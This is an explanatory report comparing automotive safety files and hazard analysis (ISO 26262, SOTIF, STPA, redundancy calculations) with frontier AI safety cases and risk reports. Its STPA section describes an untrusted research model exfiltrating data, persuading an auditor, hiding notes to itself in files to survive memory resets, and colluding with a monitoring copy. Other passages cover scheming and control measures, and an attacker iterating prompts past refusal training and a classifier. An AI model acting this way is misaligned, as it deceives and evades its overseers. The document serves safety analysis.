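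The overall rating rose from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also used the report to correct what it had previously said about itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the classifiers that detect requests about biological weapons, and how it downgraded its February verdict. A car manufacturer would have to make a similar correction if its file described a safeguard that some of its cars lacked.

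### What the law requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign as a way to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a company-wide framework and a "Model Report" for each model. The developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market.

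In the Model Report the developer describes the model, documents its risk analysis and safeguards, and justifies in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The report therefore contains most parts of a safety case, including an argument and its scope. The duties in the Act have applied since August 2025, and under the Act the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. The developer has to deliver the report but doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model.

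California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its fuller duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them;
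- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It forbids misleading statements about such risks but does not require developers to argue that the risks are acceptable, so a company could comply by accurately describing a risk that many readers would find too high.

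### The two files side by side

The table below matches the main parts of an ALKS file with the closest written counterparts from AI developers. It compares the types of document, not how convincing their contents are.

| Part of the car file | Nearest AI counterpart | Difference in form |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statement: no unreasonable risk | Overall rating in a risk report, such as "low" | A graded estimate in place of a declaration that the system meets a limit |
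| System description: functions, inputs, outputs, components, versions | System card; the description in an EU Model Report | The card mainly describes training and measured capabilities, with no list of components and their functions |
| ODD: road, speed, weather | Terms of access and use; the scope of a safety case | Limits on who may use the model and for what, within a very wide range of tasks |
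| Hazard analysis | Threat models and the pathways by which harm could occur | Concentrates on catastrophes, while the car file also covers ordinary crashes |
| Design provisions against faults and hazards | Safeguards such as classifiers, isolated environments and protection against theft | Many of them surround the model and are not part of it |
| Validation plans and results | Capability tests and alignment assessments | The developer reports results for a model, often without acceptance criteria fixed in advance |
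| Fallback: takeover request and automatic stop | Blocking of single actions; emergency plans for withdrawing a model | No single prescribed sequence that ends in a safe state |
| Safety management system | Safety framework and its governance rules | The company writes its own requirements |
| Monitoring in service | Monitoring of use, incident reports, updated risk reports | Covers use inside the company as well as by customers |

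The ODD has the loosest counterpart. A manufacturer can restrict an ALKS to dry motorways in daylight, whereas a developer usually offers a general-purpose model for open-ended use. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead of for general release. They also propose time limits. In their example, a safety case allows for one year of improvements from better instructions and tools, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer needs a new case. A car's ODD has no expiry date, but the manufacturer must also seek a new assessment when it changes the system substantially.

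The management rows also differ in who sets the safety levels. Feakins and colleagues compare the capability and security levels in AI frameworks with the safety integrity levels of engineering, which specify how much a safeguard has to reduce a risk. In the car industry, such levels come from ISO 26262, but frontier AI developers set their own, so two companies can have different duties for the same level of danger.

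The files also differ in scope. An ALKS file covers one type of vehicle that the manufacturer wants to sell, while Anthropic's August report covers several models as they stood on 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that date quite far back given the pace of development. One of the report's two main subjects, Model 2, was not for sale. A prototype car in a locked workshop endangers few people, but a developer's staff can use a powerful model on the company's code and research before any customer sees it. For new releases, Anthropic can then describe what has changed since the last report. It did so in November, when the system card included an alignment risk update written as a "delta", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

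As with the car file, some material stays confidential. Anthropic removed text from the April report where publication could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets, and gave the full version to an internal team whose job was to challenge it. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a private version of the August report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

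### Whole life or moment of release

The table compares finished documents, a stage that Feakins and colleagues consider too late in the process. They complain that work on AI safety cases concentrates on release. As evidence, they point out that Clymer and colleagues limit their framework to a "deployment window" and mention only in passing that it could also apply to training.

Their own sketch of the analysis they would prefer covers two hazardous events, a model helping to build weapons of mass destruction and a model deceiving its developers about its aims. For each, it divides the safety measures into those taken during development, at release and afterwards. The weapons example starts with the training data, because that is where the model gets its dangerous knowledge. The developer cannot remove all of this data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training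 is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards, and a named "risk owner" must decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Buhl and colleagues had already given similar advice: developers should sketch the intended argument during design and training, use it to find gaps, and keep records that may later serve as evidence. After release, developers should compare the assumptions in the safety case with real use. If the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, they should measure the actual share. They should also update the case when someone finds a new way to trick the model.

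*Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, also presents the method as a general tool for making decisions. In the institute's summary, an engineering team consults a safety case still in development when it considers training a model to refuse requests about bank theft. After release, an incident team uses the case to check whether the existing safeguards cover a newly published trick.

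Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both papers but find their treatment of the subject too thin. They object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal of separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If a problem arises in one stage and shows only in another, neither case could end up covering it. They also criticise the suggestion that arguments from a company's safety culture matter only for models with low capabilities. In their view, the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it.

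So the two sides agree that a safety case should follow a system through its life, but disagree about how much of the existing work does so. Anthropic's August report does so in part. It uses evidence about how the company trained its models, it covers a model in internal use, and later documents update it. But it assesses models that already exist. The York researchers want evidence that the safety argument changed what the developer built, and a report written after training is unlikely to provide it.

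Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers will produce adequate safety cases when they matter most. If, within four years, companies build the first AI system that outperforms the best human experts in virtually all intellectual work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case for it. Such a case would be a thorough argument that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25%.

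Greenblatt gives two main reasons. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, and he thinks no company is likely to manage this in that time. It would also have to rule out that the model is "scheming", or behaving well while it waits for a chance to act against its developers. Even if all the evidence were favourable, he might still put the probability of scheming at 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would need further arguments that reduce the risk about twelvefold. Control measures might provide a large part of this reduction, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction can't be achieved without too great a burden.

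Greenblatt also expects that a company without such a case would carry on, because a pause of several years would leave it unable to compete. He would not always want the more careful companies to stop, since they can use their models to reduce the danger from less careful ones. His percentages are personal judgements, and a reader may reasonably choose others, but the argument about incentives does not depend on them. Car manufacturers are in a very different position, because they cannot get approval without an adequate file, however strong their competitors are.

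More broadly, Greenblatt fears that writing safety cases puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe, when they should be gathering evidence about whether it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes a badly made safety case. In a good one, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development, and the argument records what they found and did. They see his complaint as a version of their own objection to "paper safety".

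The reply addresses the motive for writing a case but doesn't answer the objection about feasibility. A case that covers a model's whole life takes more work than one written for its release, and Greenblatt worries that there will be too little time. The institute's researchers also concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. They list the wording of the top-level claim as one of the open questions.

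Greenblatt concludes that where a company would go ahead anyway, it should analyse the size of the risk instead of trying to prove it acceptable. Anthropic's documents already come close to this. Anthropic wrote its February report to evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk, and the assessed risk could rise from very low to low in August while the models stayed on sale.

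## Evidence from hazard and fault analysis

Anyone who claims a system is safe or estimates its risk first needs a list of the ways it could cause harm. Car engineers draw up this list early in development and use it to decide how reliable each part has to be. For hazards caused by faults, they follow ISO 26262. Ward (2020) notes in *Automated Lane Keeping Regulations* that the ALKS regulation refers to this standard without requiring it, but Ward expects audits to follow it anyway.

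Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 130 km/h while its driver watches a film. Traffic has stopped beyond a long bend, and the car does not brake.

### Rating the hazard

Engineers find malfunctions like this one by combining each function of the car with a few guide words. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, uses four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For braking, these mean that the car does not brake, brakes too hard, brakes too weakly, or brakes intermittently. The engineers then pair each malfunction with driving situations, because a missing brake command that does no harm on an empty road can kill someone when traffic is stopped ahead.

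ISO 26262 requires three ratings for each pair. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the scales:

- Severity is the harm the event could do, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability is whether an average driver could still prevent the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

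The severity here is S3. Under the method in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers use crash statistics to estimate severity from the change in speed during the collision. A car travelling at 130 km/h that hits a stationary car of the same weight, and stays locked to it, changes speed by 65 km/h. If it hits a stationary loaded lorry instead, the change is close to the full 130 km/h. The depot study treats an impact at 25 mph (40 km/h) as potentially life-threatening, and the same vehicle carries more than ten times as much energy at 130 km/h.

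Exposure rates how likely the driving situation is, whether or not anything has failed. A commuter's car meets stopped traffic on most motorway journeys, so E4 is reasonable. Engineers can look up values for many situations in standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association.

Controllability is C3 because a system that has not detected its own fault issues no takeover request, so the driver goes on watching the film while the car covers 36 metres every second. Even a driver already watching the road needs about 136 metres to stop, given the United Nations model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². Schildbach expects C3 to apply generally to automated vehicles from Level 3 upwards.

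The three numbers add up to 10, the highest possible total, which gives the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), ASIL D. A total of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals, or a zero in any rating, require only ordinary quality management. The table shows ratings for the same missing brake command under different assumptions.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
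|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 at 130 km/h, driver watching a film | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Level 2 at 130 km/h, driver watching the road | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Level 3 at 130 km/h, queues rated as less frequent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Level 3 at 10 km/h in a traffic jam | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A and an airbag that inflates without a crash as ASIL D. It also predicts that functions move up the scale as automation increases, because drivers can help less, which is the difference between the table's first two rows.

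The third row shows how much depends on judgement. Engineers could also lower the exposure rating by dividing "standing traffic" into narrower situations, such as queues behind bends, at night or in rain. Each situation is rarer and may get a lower level, although the car meets just as many queues. An assessor therefore needs to see how the engineers divided up the situations as well as the ratings they gave. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes the broader criticism that ISO 26262 leaves the risk implicit in the three ratings and doesn't require anyone to state how large it is or how far it must fall. The paper accepts that this worked for driver assistance but proposes a more explicit method for automated driving.

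For every event that receives an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, which here could be "The system shall not fail to brake for stationary traffic in its lane." *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that all later safety requirements derive from such goals and that each requirement inherits the level of its goal. So if the film player ran on the same computer as the braking software, the manufacturer would have to develop the film player to ASIL D too, unless the manufacturer could show that the film player cannot disturb the braking software's memory or timing.

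### Three ways to look for causes

The safety goal specifies an outcome to prevent but not its possible causes. To find these, the United Nations regulation suggests fault tree analysis, failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA), and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Manufacturers may use other methods, and many use several because each finds causes that the others tend to miss.

A fault tree starts from the accident. Engineers write "no braking for stationary traffic" at the top and work down to the causes. The car does not brake if the sensors fail to detect the traffic, the computer does not order braking, *or* the brakes do not respond. The sensors fail to detect the traffic if the radar *and* the camera both miss it. The engineers add the probabilities of branches joined by "or", provided the probabilities are small, and multiply those of branches joined by "and", provided the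 branches are independent. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. If one failure is enough by itself, such as that of a fuse that feeds both sensors, it is called a single point of failure.

In an FMEA, engineers start from the parts and consider how each might fail. The radar, for example, might send nothing, point a few degrees too low, or freeze and keep sending its last image. For each failure, they trace the effect on the car and note how the system would detect it. A silent radar is easy to detect, but a frozen one is more dangerous because it can keep reporting an empty road after another car has appeared. One remedy is to number the radar's messages so that the computer can detect a repeat. An engineer working down a fault tree might have written only "radar fails" and missed the frozen radar. But an FMEA usually covers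 one failure at a time, so it is a poor way to find dangerous combinations of failures.

Engineers use both methods mainly to find things that break. In an STPA, they draw everyone and everything that gives commands, along with the feedback each receives. They then consider whether each command could be missing, be given when it does harm, come at the wrong time, or last too long or stop too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these problems could happen.

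A driver reaching for a bottle on the passenger seat might press the accelerator by accident. The software would treat this as an override and withhold the brake command, while the driver believes the car is still driving itself. Every sensor, computer and brake would have worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would not find this accident. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers it, along with cases in which a working sensor misreads the scene.

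### From ASIL D to a failure rate

ASIL D comes with a target for random hardware failures, which engineers measure in "failures in time" (FIT), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Schildbach gives the limit as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL C and B. So the hardware in the example must have fewer than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). A failure is dangerous only if it violates the safety goal, so a dead radar does not count if the car detects it and still brakes for the queue.

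At the limit of 10 FIT, or 10 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation, a fleet of a million cars that each drive themselves for 300 hours a year would have three dangerous failures a year. Engineers divide this allowance among the parts. In Schildbach's example, a supplier sells a control unit with a stated rate of 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the sensors, wiring and other hardware.

Nobody can watch a single control unit for a hundred million hours, so engineers estimate component failure rates from large numbers of parts. Industry handbooks, such as the SN 29500 standard from Siemens, list typical rates for resistors, memory chips and other components, with corrections for temperature and voltage. Suppliers also count the parts that fail in customers' cars, and run thousands of new parts in hot chambers to make them age faster. None of these sources is exact. A handbook may be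 out of date for the newest chips, and the result of a hot-chamber test depends on the accuracy of the formula that converts hours in the chamber into hours of normal use. But a resistor in next year's car is very similar to millions of resistors that engineers have already observed.

Software has no failure rate like that of hardware, because it does not wear out and a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. Schildbach describes a wide consensus that software quality depends above all on the development process and that testing the finished product is not enough. ASIL D therefore limits the failure rate of hardware but requires a stricter development process for software.

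Schildbach also considers the standard's failure rates too high to make automated vehicles acceptable. The rates are development targets, and finished systems usually fail much less often. If the manufacturer applied the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour to all failures to brake, whatever the cause, and the car met a queue once every ten hours, it could fail to brake for at most one queue in ten million.

### Two channels and a shared fuse

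In older driver assistance systems, a faulty function could switch itself off and leave the driving to the person. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 assumed this, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep driving after a fault. The manufacturer therefore needs a backup, and the calculated benefit of having one looks very large at first.

Suppose the car has two separate channels, each with its own sensor and computer, and each can order the brakes to stop the car. Each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times too often for ASIL D. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

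10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is a hundred times better than the target. But now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a common fuse, a bad batch of chips or ice across the front of the car. The rate of shared failures is:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The pair now fails a thousand times more often than first calculated and misses the target by a factor of ten. Almost all of its failures are now shared, so a third channel on the same fuse would not help. The manufacturer would have to reduce the shared portion to below 0.1%, or keep it at 1% and make each channel more than ten times as reliable.

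The first calculation also assumes that the car detects a failed channel within the hour. If a failure can stay hidden for 1,000 hours, each channel has a 1% chance of failing in that time, and the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. This again averages 10⁻⁷ per hour, even without a shared cause. ISO 26262 therefore has a separate measure for hidden faults.

The standard also gives manufacturers a financial reason to claim independence. A manufacturer may split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant parts and develop each to a lower, cheaper level, as long as the parts are sufficiently independent. Independence is particularly doubtful for software. Schildbach cites experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and the versions were likely to contain the same errors.

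### Applying the method to an AI system

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried one of these methods on frontier AI. In the scenario, which comes from an existing sketch of a safety case, an AI company lets a language model run research experiments with access to secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the model. It therefore surrounds the model with a weaker model that it does trust, a second copy of the untrusted model that looks for suspicious work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut everything down. The threat model contained 18 hazards. Mylius followed one of them, in which the model sends sensitive data out of the company, and worked out how four unsafe actions could come about:

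- The team shuts the model down too late after an attempted theft, because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The command that erases the model's memory between tasks fails because of a bug, and nothing confirms that the memory is empty.
- The auditor approves malicious code because the model has talked the auditor round. The company does not rotate its auditors, and nobody checks their decisions.
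- The model hides notes to itself in small changes to files it may edit, so it remembers its plans after each reset.

Only the bug is a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines it. In the other cases, as with the driver who leans on the accelerator, people and software act in ways the design allows, but the combination is dangerous. Mylius concludes that addressing these causes would strengthen a safety case for this scenario.

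Mylius demonstrates STPA on an imagined system. No second team analysed the same scenario with another method, so nobody knows how many of the same causes an ordinary discussion among experts would have found. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. The paper's best evidence of practical value comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius recommends a similar trial at an AI company, with one or two people and one threat model.

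According to Mylius, the developers' safety frameworks of the time mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. If a hazard is missing from such a framework, an outside reader cannot tell whether the company considered and rejected it or never thought of it. A car manufacturer has to show its method to the authority, so the authority can at least find out which happened.

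### Threat models and safety levels

Threat models are the nearest AI counterpart to a hazard list. They describe how particular harms could occur, such as how a person with little training might use a model to make a biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues find that "threat model" corresponds roughly to "hazardous event" in safety engineering.

Car engineers usually go through everything the system does and consider what happens if it goes wrong, so their list of hazards includes minor injuries. AI developers mostly start with a catastrophe and work back to the ways a model could contribute to it. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

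Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls, raise a related objection in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They complain that international commitments on AI safety focus on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen, and they warn that small risks may become intolerable at a vast scale. If a model has a billion users, a serious harm that affects one user in a million each year affects a thousand people. Developers do have limited time and staff, and some catastrophes would be irreversible, so it is reasonable to begin with the most serious hazards, as Mylius also accepts. But this does not show that the remaining hazards are small.

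The two fields also define safety levels differently. An ASIL combines severity, exposure and controllability for one event in one situation. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels depend mainly on what a model can do, which is closest to a severity rating. A full equivalent of an ASIL would also rate how many people are likely to attempt the harm and whether anyone could stop it once it had begun. Developers discuss both in their threat models but have no agreed rule for turning them into a level.

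An engineer can also derive a target failure rate from an ASIL, such as 10 FIT for ASIL D, and divide it among the parts. An AI safety level typically calls for a set of safeguards, with no agreed limit on how often they may fail. The developer can check that each safeguard exists but cannot add up their failure rates and compare the total with a target.

The car severity scale would need changes to fit frontier AI, because its top rating, S3, is the same whether one person dies or thousands do. Feakins and colleagues also point out that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, a model with even a negligible chance of causing human extinction could never be released, because the severity would be practically infinite. They refer to the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop when reducing the risk further would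 cost grossly more than it gains. This makes a decision possible, but the principle works best when the people who bear the risk have some say in what counts as reasonable. An AI company that decides this alone would be weighing its own costs against other people's safety.

### How could anyone tell that the list is complete?

Aviation's record suggests that whether safety requirements cover all the hazards deserves more attention than the reliability of individual parts. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the software met its specification. The failures came from safety requirements that did not deal with all the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software reacted to one faulty sensor, a possibility the safety requirements had not properly addressed.

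The task of an ALKS is narrow enough for its engineers to combine every function with every guide word and every class of situation. An assessor can then look for combinations that were not analysed, although this does not prove that the list is complete, since somebody had to choose the classes. For automated vehicles in general, Schildbach warns that the number of requirements may become infinite and suggests restricting the vehicle to well-defined environments.

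A developer of a general-purpose model has no such boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that hazards lie in a system's environment, and the developer does not know where customers will use the model. They suggest that developers analyse representative applications in detail, together with the companies that build them.

They also describe how nuclear engineers handle an endless range of possible events by choosing a justified worst case in each category, such as the largest credible tsunami, and designing the plant to survive it. Smaller waves then need no separate analysis. Goemans and colleagues use a similar shortcut in reverse when they test a model on the easiest harmful tasks and, if it fails, infer that it would fail at harder ones. Both arguments require events to be ordered on a scale. Tsunamis can be ordered by height, but no obvious scale covers fraud, bad medical advice and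 sabotage of a power grid. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that listing worst-case events for AI with adequate coverage may be difficult.

STPA lets analysts check that they have examined every command in their diagram, but they supply the diagram and the initial hazards themselves. For the example, Mylius assumed that a threat model already existed and took the 18 hazards from it. A later stage of the analysis might have revealed a missing hazard, but nothing guaranteed that it would.

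A rough way to estimate how many hazards have been missed is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If each team finds 20 hazards and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The teams have found 24 different hazards, so about one is missing. If only five appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 80, and the teams have missed more than half. The estimate is too low if both teams have the same training and tend to miss the same hazards.

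Developers can also check the list against later incidents. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, in which an organisation records each hazard and what it did in response. If an incident matches no entry in the log, the list was incomplete, and if such incidents keep occurring, the list is still incomplete.

### Two safeguards and an attacker who learns

AI developers also rely on backups. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and adds a separate classifier that blocks dangerous answers. In tests, each safeguard misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past both is:

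0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one attack in 10,000. If 1% of each safeguard's misses are shared, the rate roughly doubles to two in 10,000. The relative increase is much smaller than in the car because the individual miss rates are much higher. If half the misses are shared, about one attack in 200 succeeds.

All these figures are based on the assumption that attacks are drawn at random from a fixed collection, but a determined attacker builds on what works. Suppose the attacker can tell which safeguard blocked a request. On average, it takes 100 attempts to find a wording that the model accepts. The attacker keeps that wording and varies only the form of the answer, for instance by asking for it in code or in another language. After about 100 more attempts, an answer also gets past the classifier. The total is around 200 attempts, instead of the 10,000 calculated by assuming that the safeguards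 fail independently. The same trick then works nearly every time, for the attacker and for anyone who reads about it, until the company finds out and blocks it.

The assumption of independence fails here even if the two safeguards have nothing in common, because the attacker looks for inputs that defeat both. Rain can impair a car's radar and camera, but it does not adapt to defeat them. Car manufacturers do have to consider deliberate tampering and cyberattacks, but they cannot look up a failure rate for these in a handbook either.

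The company can make the search harder by hiding which safeguard refused a request, suspending accounts after repeated attempts and repairing known weaknesses quickly. A useful measure of such a defence is how long a skilled team needs to get through it. A miss rate on a fixed set of attacks gives little indication of that time.

Sometimes the attacker may be the model itself. In the scenario Mylius analysed, one of the monitors is another copy of the untrusted model, and Mylius notes that the two might collude. If the model is willing to steal code, its copy might well allow it. In the worst case, the two share every failure and the second copy adds no protection.

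Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse defences make a system more reliable, but they consider it very hard to say by how much or to show that the defences help in a given case. For both cars and AI, then, a second, different safeguard probably adds a good deal of safety but much less confidence in the safety case. A developer should install it, but should not multiply the two safeguards' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss.

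Safety engineers prefer a simple guard that they can verify thoroughly. This works where checking a result is easier than producing it. A limit on the files a model may open is one such guard. A simple guard that recognises dangerous chemistry advice is much harder to build, and a classifier trained to do this has weaknesses similar to those of the model it monitors.

### Designing a hazard out

Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they add protection against it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fire, where removing the flammable material is better than installing an extinguisher, because the extinguisher can fail and is then a hazard of its own. A car manufacturer can eliminate the hazard of the system crashing at 130 km/h by limiting it to 60 km/h.

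The Chinese company Moonshot attempted something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, so Moonshot cannot recall the copies, suspend their users or force them to keep a classifier switched on. When the British and American government institutes for AI security evaluated its predecessor, Kimi K3, the safeguards inside the model did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. NIST, the US standards agency, published the evaluation.

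Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the earlier K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal therefore measurably reduced the hazard but did not eliminate it. The released model still solves about nine-tenths as many tasks as the uncut version, and the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. Finding and repairing a flaw in a program involves much of the work needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted a model that programs well. A speed limit of 60 km/h eliminates high-speed crashes, but Moonshot could remove only the texts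 about attacks, not the ability to reason about code. Users with suitable material could also restore part of what Moonshot left out by training a downloaded model further.

Moonshot had the more modest aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own account it succeeded, since a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. This aim is a kind of acceptance criterion and, like the one for cars, it relies on a comparison. Cars are compared with a competent and careful driver, who stays much the same from year to year, whereas Moonshot compares its model with the most capable hacking model somebody else has already released. The permitted level of danger therefore rises whenever a less cautious company releases a stronger model.

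## Evidence about the behaviour of learned components

Suppose a Level 3 car is following a van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The neural network that processes the camera image classifies the photograph as a cyclist a few metres ahead, and the car brakes hard. Training had adjusted millions of numbers in the network until its outputs matched the labels on a collection of example images, none of which showed such a van. The camera, computer and wiring all work, and a programmer won't find a faulty line of code because nobody wrote a rule for recognising cyclists.

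A hazard analysis can list "brakes for an object that is not there" as a hazard, and an integrity level can indicate how much that hazard matters, but neither shows how often the network makes the mistake or what triggers it.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them. Following a plain van in daylight is known and safe. The van with the photograph is known and unsafe once an engineer has thought of it or a test car has encountered one. Many scenarios are safe although nobody has considered them, and these need no work. Unknown, unsafe scenarios are the difficult ones, because the engineers can't fix them and don't know how many there are.

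The standard calls the feature of the scene that sets off the error a "triggering condition". In the example, it is a printed picture of a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process engineers follow. They analyse the risks, look for triggering conditions and judge whether the car's response to each is acceptable. If it isn't, they change the system, perhaps by adding a radar check. They then verify the system in the hazardous scenarios they know and search for ones they don't know. They stop when the estimated chance of meeting a remaining hazardous scenario is small enough.

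Test driving finds errors slowly, so researchers also search for them directly. Borg and colleagues describe several methods. A tester can alter a picture in a way that should make no difference and check whether the output changes. Two similar networks can process the same picture, and if their outputs differ, at least one is wrong. In a simulator, a search algorithm can vary a scene step by step and keep the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. These methods find errors efficiently, but when a search finds none, there may still be errors in cases it did not cover.

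SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks. If someone prints a picture to make cars brake, that counts as a security problem. For frontier AI, the same exclusion would leave out many of the most dangerous inputs, since people who want harmful help write them on purpose.

### Rules for data and training

Annex 4 of the ALKS regulation offers assessors little guidance on learned components. Its one requirement about learning is to document the data processing of algorithms that learn continuously. Assessors may ask about training done before the car is sold, under the general provisions on design methods and validation, but the annex sets no criteria for a good answer. In 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in vehicles, partly because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes".

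ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for this purpose, in 2024. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. The imaginary cyclist is an output insufficiency, because the network computed what its training had prepared it to compute. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* adds that the specification describes properties that a manufacturer can use to build a claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

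Nine of these properties concern data: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. For a collection of pedestrian images, completeness would mean, for example, that it includes people in wheelchairs. Independence would mean that pictures from one drive do not appear in both the training data and the test data, because the network would then be tested on near copies of images it had learned from. Temporality would be a problem if the images were taken before electric scooters existed. Traceability lets an assessor follow a wrong label back to its source.

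The assessor can therefore inspect the data much as an engineer inspects the material for a brake disc. But good data doesn't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from it. To connect the two, a manufacturer can use a method from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

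1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network must help to meet. If a conventional component provides a backup, the network may have less to prove.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these duties into something they can measure on the network. A duty to identify pedestrians "in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a person may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
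3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and produce separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. Learning: they train the network, record their choices and test it on the developers' test set.
5. Verification: they test it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Deployment: they install the network in the complete system and test that system in its operating conditions.

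Each stage ends with a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together the pieces form a safety case for the network. Engineers may have to repeat stages, for instance if they find gaps in the data during verification.

Hawkins and colleagues limit the method to the learned component. They take the acceptable level of risk as given and state in the argument their assumption that the requirements passed down to the network are correct. If a requirement is wrong, the network can go through all six stages and still be dangerous, the kind of failure Bloomfield and Rushby describe in aviation. The method also focuses on networks trained on labelled examples before deployment.

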